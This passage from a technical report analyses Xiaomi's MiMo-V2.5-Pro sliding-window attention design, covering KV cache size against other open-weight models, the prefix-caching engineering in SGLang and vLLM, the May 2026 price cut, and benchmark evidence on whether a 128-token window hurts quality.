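The measured drop is slightly smaller than predicted, probably because reading a chunk also involves fixed overhead that the operation count ignores, such as sending tokens between chips that hold different experts. If the fixed work per token were equivalent to 105 billion operations instead of 85 billion, the prediction would be 0.12. Xiaomi also presents the curve as being for the MiMo-V2.5 series, without specifying whether it measured V2.5-Pro or the smaller MiMo-V2.5, for which the operation count predicts 0.08.

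Whichever model it was, the curve rules out nearly constant computation per token. But it can't confirm the sevenfold saving, because Xiaomi has no version of the model that uses only global attention for comparison.

### How the cache compares with other models'

An all-global version of V2.5-Pro is a convenient baseline but a weak one, because other developers have also found ways to shrink the cache. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* compares estimated cache sizes for recent open-weight models in two groups, above and below 500 billion parameters. V2.5-Pro has the second-smallest cache in the upper group, after DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and MiMo-V2.5 has the second-smallest in the lower group, after DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

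The figures in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* can be used to check this ranking. The gallery lists V2.5-Pro at 358 kilobytes per token (350 in units of 1,024 bytes), which is the full amount before the software deletes anything from the windows. This makes it look like one of the most wasteful models there. The table below counts only what stays in the cache as the context grows, using 16-bit numbers for every model. It uses the later K2.5 and M2.5 versions in place of Kimi-K2 and MiniMax-M2.

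| Model | Total parameters | Layers that keep the whole context | Cache per added token | Cache at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230B | 62 | 254 kB | 33.3 GB |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 78 | 110 kB | 14.4 GB |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1T | 61 | 70 kB | 9.2 GB |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02T | 10 | 51 kB | 6.8 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 61, compressed | 9.8 kB | 1.3 GB |

MiniMax-M2.5 has the conventional design in this group and uses grouped-query attention over the whole context in every layer. It needs five times as much cache per token as V2.5-Pro, although it has less than a quarter of the parameters.

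All 61 of Kimi-K2.5's layers are global, yet it needs only 1.4 times as much cache as V2.5-Pro. It uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the keys and values of all heads into one shared list of 512 numbers, plus 64 for position. Each layer therefore stores 576 numbers per token, against 2,560 in a global layer of V2.5-Pro. At contexts below about 2,000 tokens, Kimi's cache is the smaller of the two, because the windows still make up much of V2.5-Pro's cache. GLM-5 also uses MLA, but its cache is larger than Kimi's because it has more layers and stores an extra key of 128 numbers in each, which it uses to select the tokens to attend to.

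A developer can combine the two methods. Ling 2.6, another trillion-parameter model released in April 2026, has ten MLA layers and 70 layers whose memory doesn't grow with the context. According to Raschka, its cache grows by about 11.5 kilobytes per token, less than a quarter of the growth in V2.5-Pro. Xiaomi reduced the number of global layers but kept a fairly large cache in each.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, shrank the cache further by merging tokens. In V4-Pro, 30 of the 61 layers combine every four tokens into a single cache entry, a weighted average whose weights the model learns to compute (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The other 31 layers combine every 128 tokens. Each entry has 512 numbers, which serve as both key and value for all 128 query heads. The layers that merge four tokens also store a key of 128 numbers per entry, which they use to pick the 1,024 most relevant entries for each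 new token. These layers each store (512 + 128) / 4 = 160 numbers per token, and the others each store 512 / 128 = 4. The whole model stores 4,924 numbers per token, compared with 25,600 in V2.5-Pro. Because merging loses detail in the most recent text, every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed in a sliding window, the same size as Xiaomi's.

DeepSeek also stores its numbers in smaller formats than the table assumes. Most of each cache entry is in FP8, and the keys used for selection are in a 4-bit format. This halves the cache again, to about 4.9 kilobytes per token, or roughly 5 GB at a million tokens. V2.5-Pro needs 54 GB at that length in 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek puts its cache at about 2 percent of the size of a common baseline, which has eight key-value heads of dimension 128 in every layer. V2.5-Pro's cache is 18 percent of the size of that baseline.

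The gap has widened since. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, reports 890 bytes of cache per token for a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network. In that model, 38 layers share four long-range caches of 4-bit numbers. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released the same month, still adds 51 kilobytes per token, stored in 16 bits. At equal precision, it would still add 16 times as much as DeepSeek's model.

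DeepSeek has also limited how much computation grows with context length, a growth that remains in Xiaomi's global layers. When the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, V4.1-Flash's computation per generated token increases by only a quarter, by a count that gives low-precision operations less weight. V2.5-Pro's operations increase almost elevenfold over the same range.

Another developer tried a similar remedy in Naive-N0.5-Flash, a model derived from the smaller MiMo-V2.5 and released in September 2026. It replaces the nine global layers with sparse ones that attend to at most 2,048 selected tokens. Raschka notes that the selection limits the attention computation but not how much history the model stores. The cache grows slightly, by 2.3 kilobytes per token, because the model needs extra keys to make the selection.

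## What did it take to get that saving in a running service?

At first, Xiaomi's servers got very little of the sevenfold memory saving. Xiaomi had built its API on version 0.5.5 of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. SGLang's HiCache component keeps the KV cache of a finished request so that a later request beginning with the same tokens can reuse it. HiCache has three tiers: GPU memory, the same machine's ordinary (CPU) memory, and external storage that many machines share. According to *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series*, that version of HiCache could support sliding-window layers only by storing the keys and values of every token in every layer.

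The sliding-window layers still did little computation, but the memory saving was gone. The shortcut was common because keeping everything in the cache avoids deleting data that is needed later. Kwon (2025), in *[V1] Allow sliding window + prefix caching*, allowed prefix caching for sliding-window models in vLLM on the grounds that vLLM's cache manager ignored the window anyway.

Xiaomi's engineering post covers both V2.5-Pro and the smaller MiMo-V2.5. It mostly gives one figure for both models, so its measurements apply to the series rather than to V2.5-Pro alone.

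### Why agents depend on the prefix cache

An agent usually sends its whole history each time it calls the model. Suppose it makes 100 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens. The history ends at 200,000 tokens, but the model receives 10.1 million input tokens in total, of which only 2 percent are new. With 672 calls, as in Xiaomi's compiler demonstration, 0.3 percent would be new if the agent never shortened its history.

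With a prefix cache, the model loads the keys and values of those repeated tokens instead of reprocessing them at every call, and runs prefill only on the new tokens. SGLang finds reusable tokens with a prefix tree. Requests that begin with the same instructions share a path, which branches where their texts diverge. For a new request, SGLang follows the matching path as far as it can and reuses the cache recorded along it.

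### Two pools of memory

SGLang sets aside a pool of GPU memory for the KV cache and divides it into slots. If all layers share one pool, a token's slot has room for its keys and values in every layer, so the software can't free the sliding-window part while the global layers still need the rest. Xiaomi therefore made two pools, one for the ten global layers and a much smaller one for the 60 sliding-window layers.

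A token now has a slot in the global pool and, while it is recent enough, another in the sliding-window pool. Token 50,000 might be in global slot 812 and sliding-window slot 37. The scheduler and the prefix tree work only with global slot numbers, and a table maps each of these to its sliding-window slot, if it has one. Before the scheduler admits a request, it checks that both pools have room.

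The software deletes entries outside the window only after each chunk of a long input, after every so many tokens of output, and at the end of the request. So the sliding-window pool sometimes holds more than 128 tokens per request. While V2.5-Pro reads a chunk of 16,000 tokens, its sliding-window layers need about 4.9 GB to hold the whole chunk, compared with 39 MB for the window alone.

Xiaomi applied the same separation to CPU memory and external storage, and only entries inside a valid window move between the tiers. This also makes it easier to overlap loading with computation. When the cache for a request's prefix is in CPU memory, the software has to copy it to the GPU, and if it copies all the layers first, the GPU waits. Xiaomi's version copies one layer's cache while the GPU computes another layer.

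For a prefix of 200,000 tokens, the cache of one global layer in V2.5-Pro is about 1 GB and that of one sliding-window layer is 0.7 MB. The software can use the computing time of six or seven sliding-window layers to bring in the next gigabyte. An all-global model would need another gigabyte for every layer. Xiaomi describes the remaining cost of loading as close to zero but gives no timings. (Layer 1 is global and has no earlier layer to hide behind, so its cache has to start moving before the computation does.)

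### When matching tokens are not enough

In an ordinary prefix tree, if the tokens are the same, their keys and values are the same, and the cache can supply them. With sliding windows, the cache can't always supply them, because the tree may still list a sequence of tokens after the software has deleted most of its sliding-window entries.

Take a model with a window of 4 and a finished request of 12 tokens. The cache now looks like this:

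| Tokens | Global layers | Sliding-window layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | stored | deleted |
| 9–12 | stored | stored |

A new request begins with the same first 10 tokens and then continues differently. An ordinary tree matches all 10, so the model starts computing at token 11. In a sliding-window layer, token 11 attends to tokens 8, 9, 10 and itself. Tokens 9 and 10 are in the cache, but token 8 is gone, and its slot may now contain a key and value from another request. The program then computes attention with the wrong numbers, and the answer can be wrong without a crash or an error message.

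Xiaomi's remedy is to reuse only what it calls the "window-safe length". For a window of W tokens, this is the largest m that meets two conditions:

- the first m tokens match and their global entries are stored
- the sliding-window entries of the last W of those tokens, m − W + 1 to m, are also stored (or of all m tokens, if m is smaller than W)

In the example, m = 10 would require tokens 7 to 10, m = 9 would require 6 to 9, and so on. None of these windows is complete, so the window-safe length is zero. The model has to process all 10 matching tokens again, even though their global entries are intact.

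If the new request had repeated all 12 tokens and added more, as an agent's next call normally does, the window covering tokens 9 to 12 would have been complete and the service could have reused the whole prefix. The problem arises when requests branch off in the middle of a stored sequence, such as when many users share the same long instructions but ask different questions, or when an agent rewrites part of its history.

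If the software had also kept the sliding-window entries for tokens 3 to 6, the new request could have reused the cache for six tokens and recomputed only four. Xiaomi keeps extra windows like this at fixed positions in short and medium-length sequences, but doesn't state the spacing. In V2.5-Pro, one extra window takes as much memory as 768 tokens of global cache, so keeping one every 8,000 tokens would enlarge the cache by about 10 percent.

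The tiers can also hold different parts of a prefix. Its global entries may be in CPU memory while the window it needs exists only on the GPU, and if the GPU copy then disappears, the usable match shrinks. Xiaomi's software checks for such gaps when it finishes a prefill or merges parts of the tree, and copies the missing windows to CPU memory. The external storage also used to delete popular prefixes as unused, because the GPU and CPU tiers handled all the requests for them. This left other machines without a copy, so the software now queries the external copy from time to time to prevent its deletion.

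Xiaomi says the stricter matching rule slightly lowers the hit rate for a given number of cached tokens. But the same memory holds several times as many tokens, and Xiaomi says the hit rate for a fixed amount of storage improved greatly.

### What the changes gained

In decoding, the effective capacity of the cache rose to about five times its previous level. The layer counts of V2.5-Pro allow seven times, and Xiaomi doesn't explain the difference. The memory used by the sliding-window pool may account for part of it. If that pool took up 29 percent of all cache memory, the remaining 71 percent would hold five times as many tokens as before instead of seven.

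Agents' long histories fill the GPU's memory before its arithmetic units have enough work, so freeing memory lets the GPU decode more requests in each batch. Xiaomi also stopped reserving GPU memory for requests waiting to decode, and now keeps their caches in CPU memory until decoding starts.

In prefill, the smaller cache let Xiaomi spread the experts over fewer chips. Xiaomi divides the experts among a group of chips, a method called expert parallelism, and each chip needs room for both its share of the experts and the cache. V2.5-Pro's experts would take up about 31 GB per chip in a group of 32, or 63 GB in a group of 16. Xiaomi doesn't publish its group sizes, so these are only illustrations. Once the software stored only the windows, Xiaomi could halve the number of chips in a group, and it reports about 40 percent better end-to-end performance. A smaller group sends less data between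 machines, spends less time waiting for its slowest member, and spreads the work more evenly because each machine holds more experts.

The 40 percent gain is an indirect benefit of the sliding windows. Xiaomi doesn't define "performance" or describe the mix of requests behind the figure. Some of its other gains were unrelated to the model's design. For example, turning off a Linux kernel memory-management setting that had been stalling chips at random improved performance by about 10 percent.

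### Hit rates of 93 percent

Xiaomi reports that its servers find 93 percent of input in the cache on average, and 95 percent or more for heavy users. The average applies to customers who use what Xiaomi calls mainstream, high-quality harnesses, the programs that run an agent's loop and assemble its requests. A harness that puts the current time at the top of every request, for example, would stop the request from matching the cache from the first line on.

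Raising the hit rate from 93 to 95 percent reduces the share of tokens left to process from 7 percent to 5, or by more than a quarter. The share of computation saved is a little smaller than the hit rate, because the new tokens come at the end of the input, where attention requires the most computation. For V2.5-Pro with an input of 200,000 tokens, processing only the last 7 percent takes about 10 percent of the operations needed for the whole input.

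Other models reach similar cache hit rates. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a test on Nvidia B200 chips with an agent workload. The hit rate was 73 percent in GPU memory and nearly 20 percent in the offloaded cache, or about 93 percent in total if both are shares of all input. High hit rates come mainly from agents sending the same input repeatedly and from having enough storage to keep it, and MiMo's sliding windows reduce the amount of storage needed.

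LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026), a post from the research organisation where SGLang began, shows how much the storage matters. LMSYS simulated 48 clients, each holding a 60-round conversation with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and adding 4,096 input tokens per round. With GPU memory alone, the four H200 chips processed 9,400 input tokens per second, including cached ones. Adding CPU memory raised this to 14,300. Adding 500 GiB of external storage as well kept the cache hit rate near 98 percent and raised the speed to 145,500.

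Xiaomi's external tier is its own system, called GCache. It runs on spare memory and solid-state drives in the GPU machines, so it needs no dedicated storage servers. GCache has lost one of these hosts nearly every day since launch. It still keeps only one copy of each entry, because the model can recompute a lost KV cache, although this takes time.

A large cache helps only if each request reaches a machine that has the right part of it. Xiaomi's router gives every prefill machine a score:

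score = match weight × share of the prefix already cached − current load

The router sends the request to the machine with the highest score. The match weight determines how much extra load a machine may carry before the router prefers one with less of the prefix. Xiaomi credits this routing with about 25 percent more hits in CPU memory and about 30 percent more input processed per machine.

*Serving Hybrid Models at Scale in llm-d* reports a comparable effect with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 16 servers. At 40 requests per second, adding a CPU memory tier raised throughput by about 75 percent. When the router also took the tier's contents into account, the gain was about 115 percent.

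Xiaomi also changed the order of the queue. The router now gives priority to requests with few uncached tokens, and raises each request's priority as it waits so that the others aren't put off forever. This cut the 90th-percentile wait for the first token by 30 percent for long requests, and short requests waited about as long as before.

### Keeping long and short requests apart

Even with caching, the work of attending to a prefix grows with its length in the ten global layers. The chips in a group must exchange tokens after each layer's attention step before the experts can start, so a chip with a short request has to wait for one with a long request. Requests that share a chunk of prefill slow each other down in the same way.

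Xiaomi therefore sorts requests by length into three groups (up to 64K tokens, 64K to 256K, and 256K to a million) and runs each group separately. It reports that average prefill throughput improved significantly but gives no figure.

### How far the architecture explains the price cut

On 27 May 2026, Xiaomi cut the API prices of the V2.5 series by up to 99 percent and stopped charging more for long inputs. Its *API Pricing* (2026) had listed the old prices five days earlier. In November, Xiaomi was still charging the new prices for V2.6-Pro.

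| V2.5-Pro, per million tokens | Before, input up to 256K | Before, input of 256K–1M | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.0036 |
| Uncached input | $1.00 | $2.00 | $0.435 |
| Output | $3.00 | $6.00 | $0.87 |

For V2.5-Pro, the 99 percent cut applies only to cached input in requests of more than 256K tokens. Uncached input became 57 to 78 percent cheaper and output 71 to 86 percent. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026) attributes the cut to the HiCache work, which reduced the data moving between tiers to nearly a seventh and let the service cache nearly five times as many tokens. That would explain a five- to sevenfold fall in the cost of keeping and moving cached input, but the price of cached input fell 56-fold for shorter requests and 111-fold for longer ones. Higher throughput may account for some of the rest, but Xiaomi publishes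 no costs that would show how much. Competition was probably a large part of the reason. The news aggregator traeai describes Xiaomi as following DeepSeek, which had cut its price for cached input from 0.1 to 0.025 yuan per million tokens. Xiaomi set the same price, although its model stores about five times as many numbers per token as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Charging one price for all lengths was also a commercial choice, since long inputs still cost more to process.

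For an agent with a cache hit rate of 93 percent and requests below 256K tokens, a million input tokens now cost 3.4 cents instead of 25.6. About 90 percent of the 3.4 cents comes from the 7 percent of tokens that miss the cache.

### What SGLang and vLLM support now

Xiaomi contributed part of its work to SGLang, which has since gained a more general solution. In the design LMSYS published in August 2026, all models use the same kind of prefix tree, and each model attaches the types of cache it needs. The software follows the matching tokens through the tree and checks at every node whether each type of cache is usable. It continues past a node that fails, since a later one may pass, and returns the deepest node that passed every check. For a model like V2.5-Pro, that node gives the window-safe length. The design covers all three HiCache tiers. LMSYS tested the combination of global and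 sliding-window caches on DeepSeek-V4 but not on a MiMo model.

SemiAnalysis' *SGLang* describes another method in HiCache, which stores only the global entries outside the GPU and recomputes the window when the prefix is used again. SemiAnalysis considers this faster than fetching the window. But for V2.5-Pro, an exact rebuild would have to go back as far as the 60 sliding-window layers reach together, which is up to 7,620 tokens. That is still far less recomputation than a prefix of half a million tokens would need.

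SemiAnalysis also reports a caching fault in SGLang that a speed test would not have caught. The software was copying cached entries to the wrong positions when transferring them between prefill and decoding machines. In a test of 128 questions about facts hidden in a shared prefix of 127,500 tokens, SGLang answered two correctly before the repair and all 128 after it.

vLLM manages with a single pool. As vLLM's *Hybrid KV Cache Manager* explains, it divides the memory into blocks of equal size and sorts the layers into groups, so that layers in the same group can share block numbers. V2.5-Pro suits this scheme well. Its 70 main layers all store the same amount per token and divide evenly into one group of ten global layers and six groups of ten sliding-window layers. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 52 sliding-window layers and ten global ones, which leaves a group with eight places empty.

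To find a usable prefix, vLLM first scans the global entries from the beginning until one is missing. It then searches backwards from that point for a complete window. The window needs only W − 1 stored tokens (127 in V2.5-Pro), because the new token takes the last place in its own window.

Until recently, moving the cache out of GPU memory could undo this saving. Toledo and colleagues at IBM and Red Hat describe how vLLM went back to storing every token in every layer when a user turned on offloading. Lower speed was the only sign of the problem. Their version loads only the window for sliding-window layers. With ten prompts of 128,000 tokens, it read back the caches of two gpt-oss models 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast. It still writes out the full cache for every layer, but this causes less delay because the writing happens in the background.

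The vLLM project estimates that its window-aware allocation also increases cache capacity for gpt-oss-120b by a factor of 1.77. Half of that model's layers are global, so the maximum gain is a factor of two. Xiaomi's fivefold gain is larger, but it is a smaller fraction of the maximum its design allows.

The results of Toledo and colleagues depended on a change that vLLM had not yet merged when they published. V2.5-Pro itself also needed a special build of vLLM, according to vLLM's *XiaomiMiMo/MiMo-V2.5-Pro* guide, because the stable release could not yet run the V2.5 models when the guide was written.

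## Does a 128-token window make the model worse?

The evidence suggests that a 128-token window does little harm to performance on short inputs, as long as the sliding-window layers have the attention sink bias and the model keeps enough global layers. On long inputs, the results conflict. The hybrid design did better than full attention in Xiaomi's first comparison, but worse in later tests by Xiaomi and by MiniMax, another Chinese lab. This evidence all comes from other models, because nobody has published a version of V2.5-Pro that uses only global attention.

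V2.5-Pro relies on its ten global layers for all long-distance lookups. If those layers lack the capacity for this, or never learn to do it well, the model should get worse at tasks that depend on distant text.

Google's tests in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) don't show such damage, although Xiaomi cites the report as evidence of it. Google found that changing the ratio of local to global layers had a minimal effect on perplexity, even at seven to one. It also varied the window in two models with 2 billion parameters and concluded that the window could shrink significantly without affecting perplexity.

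Those results don't rule out the concern, because rare failures barely change perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, and most tokens are easy to predict from the last few words. Suppose one token in 200 depends on text outside the window, and the model now gives those tokens a seventh of the probability it used to. Its loss on them rises by about 2, so the average loss rises by about 0.01 and perplexity by about 1 percent. That increase would barely show on the chart, even though the model may have lost most of its long-range memory.

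### Xiaomi's comparison

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* compares four versions of a dense model with 32 billion parameters. One had only global layers. The other three were hybrids: one with a 128-token window and no sink, one with a 128-token window and the sink, and one with a 512-token window and the sink. Xiaomi trained all four on 250 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192, then on 40 billion tokens in sequences of 32,768. It then fine-tuned them on long inputs and step-by-step reasoning.

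The table gives all the published scores. Higher is better, and a dash means that Xiaomi published no score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | All global | 128, no sink | 128, sink | 512, sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 57.3 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| BBH | varied reasoning puzzles | 54.7 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 53.2 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 54.9 |
| GSM8K | school maths | 34.2 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 37.9 |
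| MATH | competition maths | 9.5 | 8.9 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| CMMLU | exam questions in Chinese | 50.3 | – | 53.3 | 52.3 |
| MBPP | short Python programs | 54.7 | – | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| GSM-Infinite | maths problems in long texts | 12.3 | – | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| NoLiMa | finding facts that share no keywords with the question | 49.7 | – | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| RULER, 32K | finding and tracking planted items | 89.4 | – | 89.4 | 84.7 |
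| MRCR | finding one of several similar passages in a long chat | 32.5 | – | 34.4 | 19.6 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | olympiad-level maths | 45.5 | – | 47.1 | – |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 40.0 | – | 43.9 | – |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 41.7 | – | 48.1 | – |
| Average of the last three | | 42.4 | – | 46.3 | – |

Without the sink, the 128-token hybrid scored 2.4 points lower than full attention on MMLU and 2.3 points lower on BBH. It matched or beat full attention on every benchmark in the table when the sink was included.

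The 512-token hybrid did about as well as the 128-token hybrid on the first seven benchmarks, which use short inputs. On long inputs it scored much lower, by 12.7 points on NoLiMa and 14.8 on MRCR, even though most of its layers could attend to four times as much text.

In *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), adding a learned sink also raised the scores of image encoders with 128-token windows, by 1.0 and 1.3 points in two different layouts. Those windows extend both forwards and backwards over pieces of an image, so the result is weak evidence for the size of the effect in a language model.

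### How solid are the scores?

The short benchmarks are weak evidence that the windows do no harm, because many of them hardly depend on distant text. A Microsoft-led team showed this in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*. They took full-attention models and, without retraining them, limited each token in every layer to attending to the first four tokens of the text and the 60 most recent ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, still averaged 73.0 on six short benchmarks, down from 73.7. But when it had to write out solutions to GSM8K problems, its score fell from 75.6 to zero. Doubling the window to 128 raised it to only 1.7, and on RULER the model scored 12.4 instead of 98.6.

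V2.5-Pro wouldn't fail in this way because, unlike these models, it has global layers and was trained with the windows. But the experiment shows that a model can lose most of its ability to use the context while its average on such benchmarks barely changes, so the long-input rows matter most in Xiaomi's table.

Some of these differences may also be due to chance. Two equally good models would typically differ by about 0.6 points on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. The 2.4-point loss without the sink is much larger than that, but the 1.0-point gain with it is less certain. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the hybrid's 6.4-point lead is about 13 questions, and two equally good models could easily differ by ten. On AIME, the lead is about one problem out of 60. Two training runs of the same design would also differ somewhat, and Xiaomi reports no repeated runs to show by how much.

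The full-attention baseline may also have been at a disadvantage, since Xiaomi lists the sink only for the hybrids. The comparison therefore changes both the windows and the sink. A fifth version, with only global layers and the sink, would have shown how much of the lead came from the windows.

In principle, an all-global model can do almost everything a hybrid can, since its heads can learn to put nearly all their weight on the last 128 tokens. If the hybrid still scores higher, it has probably learned more from the same training. That advantage might not last, because the test models were trained on 290 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the 27 trillion in V2.5-Pro's pre-training, and a restriction that helps a model early in training could limit it later.

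V2.5-Pro is also a mixture of experts with 32 times as many parameters as the test models, although it uses 42 billion per token, which is not far from their 32 billion. Its context is 32 times as long as the longest sequences in the test. Xiaomi didn't vary the hybrid ratio in these experiments or state which ratio the test models had. It calls the study exploratory and warns that the findings come from one scale, dataset and training procedure.

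### Why would a smaller window help?

Xiaomi's main hypothesis is that a narrow window leaves the global layers to handle all long-range dependencies, so they learn to do this well. Xiaomi also suggests that narrow windows keep the model from fitting accidental patterns, but it reports no results that separate the two effects.

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) offers more direct evidence for the division of labour by tracking retrieval heads, the attention heads that find a relevant earlier token and copy information from it. The gradient shows how strongly training is pushing each head to change. The retrieval heads in the global layers received a substantial share of the gradient early in training when the windows were small, but only much later when the windows were larger. A model with a 2,048-token window also ended up with noticeably fewer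 strong retrieval heads.

The paper calls this "Large-Window Laziness". Most useful connections in ordinary text are between nearby tokens. If the window covers them, the sliding-window layers can reduce the loss by themselves, which leaves the global layers little to learn from.

*Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization*, by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, measures the effect in models with 1.4 billion parameters, windows of 128 to 2,048 tokens, and xLSTM layers as the long-term memory. On tests of finding planted facts, averaged over all text lengths, the 128-token model scored 16 points higher than the 2,048-token model, nearly double its score. In texts of 131,000 tokens, the models with short windows found about 30 percent of single planted facts, while the 2,048-token model found almost none.

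They also tried to get the benefits of both window sizes by randomly setting the window to 128 or 2,048 tokens for each training batch, then using only the larger window for the last tenth of training. This model found planted facts about as well as the 128-token model, even though it ran with a 2,048-token window. It averaged 40.8 on short tasks, compared with 39.8 for the 128-token model and 40.9 for the one trained only at 2,048. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, since the harm evidently comes from letting the model rely on a large window throughout training rather than from using one afterward.

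Small windows also did better when the researchers tested them with full-attention layers, a setup closer to V2.5-Pro's design, but that test covered only texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

Results on long-context tasks that involve more than finding a planted sentence fit less well. In Xiaomi's own test, the 512-token hybrid did much worse than the 128-token one at finding facts but scored the same on GSM-Infinite, which also uses long texts. If its global layers had learned all long-range work badly, that score should have dropped too. In the Meta study, the 128-token xLSTM model did worse than the 2,048-token one (4.7 against 7.3) on BABILong, which hides the facts for a reasoning puzzle inside a book, though these scores are so low that small models may be unable to do the task.

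### Other developers chose wider windows

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reached a different conclusion from Xiaomi. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter coding model with three sliding-window layers for every global one. The team chose a window of 1,024 tokens because it did better than 512 on quality benchmarks, but they give no scores and don't mention testing 128. They call this consistent with Google's findings, although smaller windows didn't increase perplexity in Google's Gemma 3 tests.

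The two results may be compatible. If JetBrains used mostly short tests, a wider window should help, as it did in the Meta study, where 128 tokens was the worst of the five sizes on short tasks. JetBrains also lists no learned sink among its model's components, and Xiaomi's results suggest that narrow windows need one. In addition, JetBrains wanted its model to run fast on a single H100, and a 1,024-token window was small enough for that.

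*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) uses a 128-token window as the default in its experiments, citing gpt-oss and MiMo-V2.5. This choice shows the influence of those two designs, but it doesn't test how well a 128-token window works.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax makes the best-documented case against hybrids. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined full attention with linear attention, which compresses all earlier text into a fixed-size memory. For M2, released in October 2025, MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer.

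Haohai Sun, M2's pre-training lead, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that MiniMax chose full attention mainly because it is hard to measure what a model loses when its attention uses less compute. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench. MiniMax noticed only at a larger scale that the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which the model has to find one fact to know which fact to look for next. The team then built a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not know whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model.

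Three of those four benchmarks are also in Xiaomi's table. One would also expect V2.5-Pro's layout to have trouble with multi-hop reasoning, because each search that depends on an earlier result needs another global layer.

Sun also points to immature software, with poor support for prefix caching and speculative decoding, though that complaint was mostly about linear attention. Xiaomi has since shown that prefix caching can work with sliding windows, but it took a lot of engineering.

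MiniMax tried sliding windows as well. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), it converted full-attention models into hybrids and continued their pre-training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, with various ratios, layouts and position settings. It compared one such hybrid with full attention at the scale of M2, which has 230 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Full attention | Hybrid |
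|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, common words, 32K | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128K | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several questions at once, 128K | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| MTOB, translating into English with a grammar book in the context | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software (fine-tuned) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| BrowseComp-zh, searching the web in Chinese (fine-tuned) | 32.8 | 28.7 |
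| τ²-Bench, telecom support (fine-tuned) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail support (fine-tuned) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The two models tied on RULER's common-word test at 32,000 tokens but were 18 points apart at 128,000. Xiaomi's 32-billion-parameter models also tied on RULER at 32,000 tokens, the longest length Xiaomi tested, so its comparison could have missed a similar gap at longer lengths. The hybrid also did worse on several of the agent tasks, and V2.5-Pro is mainly for agents. But it did better at retail support and scored five points higher on the search benchmark XBench.

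The main objection is that MiniMax added the windows to models already trained without them, which Sun gives as the likely cause of the failure. Retrieval heads form early in pre-training, and without windows they can form in any layer. If a window is later added to one of those layers, its retrieval heads can no longer reach distant text, and further training can hardly move retrieval to other layers. Xiaomi trained with windows from the start, so retrieval heads could form only in the global layers. Sun's explanation fits Xiaomi's hypothesis fairly well, even though MiniMax and Xiaomi chose opposite designs.

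Sun says the problem had nothing to do with attention sinks, and MiniMax did try adding sink tokens. MiniMax doesn't give the window size, so we can't tell from these results whether 128 tokens is too narrow. They do show that a developer can't easily add this design to a finished model. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that MiniMax has since moved from full attention to sparse attention for M3, the successor to M2.

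### How few global layers are too few?

Xiaomi later found losses in hybrids trained from scratch, so conversion can't be the whole explanation. Its results also suggest that too few global layers are a bigger risk than narrow windows.

*HySparse* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared full attention at two model sizes with hybrids that used a 128-token window and learned sinks. The 7-billion-parameter dense hybrid had three sliding-window layers per global layer. The 80-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts hybrid had a nominal ratio of 11:1, with five global layers out of 49.

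| Benchmark | 7B, full | 7B, hybrid 3:1 | 80B, full | 80B, hybrid 11:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.8 | 54.9 |
| BBH | 52.2 | 54.0 | 56.1 | 48.2 |
| GSM8K | 33.3 | 35.6 | 53.8 | 45.3 |
| DROP | 53.1 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| RULER, 16K | 93.0 | 91.6 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| RULER, 32K | 88.2 | 84.2 | 82.1 | 69.5 |

At 3:1, the hybrid was level with full attention or slightly ahead on most of the short benchmarks, as in the V2-Flash report. But it lost more than nine points on DROP, which tests counting and arithmetic based on a passage and wasn't included in the 32-billion-parameter comparison. It also lost four points on RULER at 32,000 tokens, mostly on the hardest retrieval test, where it scored 53.4 against 75.8 for full attention. The 32-billion-parameter hybrid had tied with full attention on RULER at that length, so Xiaomi's own experiments disagree. Xiaomi had reason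 to show hybrids at their best in the V2-Flash report, which introduced one, while *HySparse* uses them as the baseline for its own design to beat.

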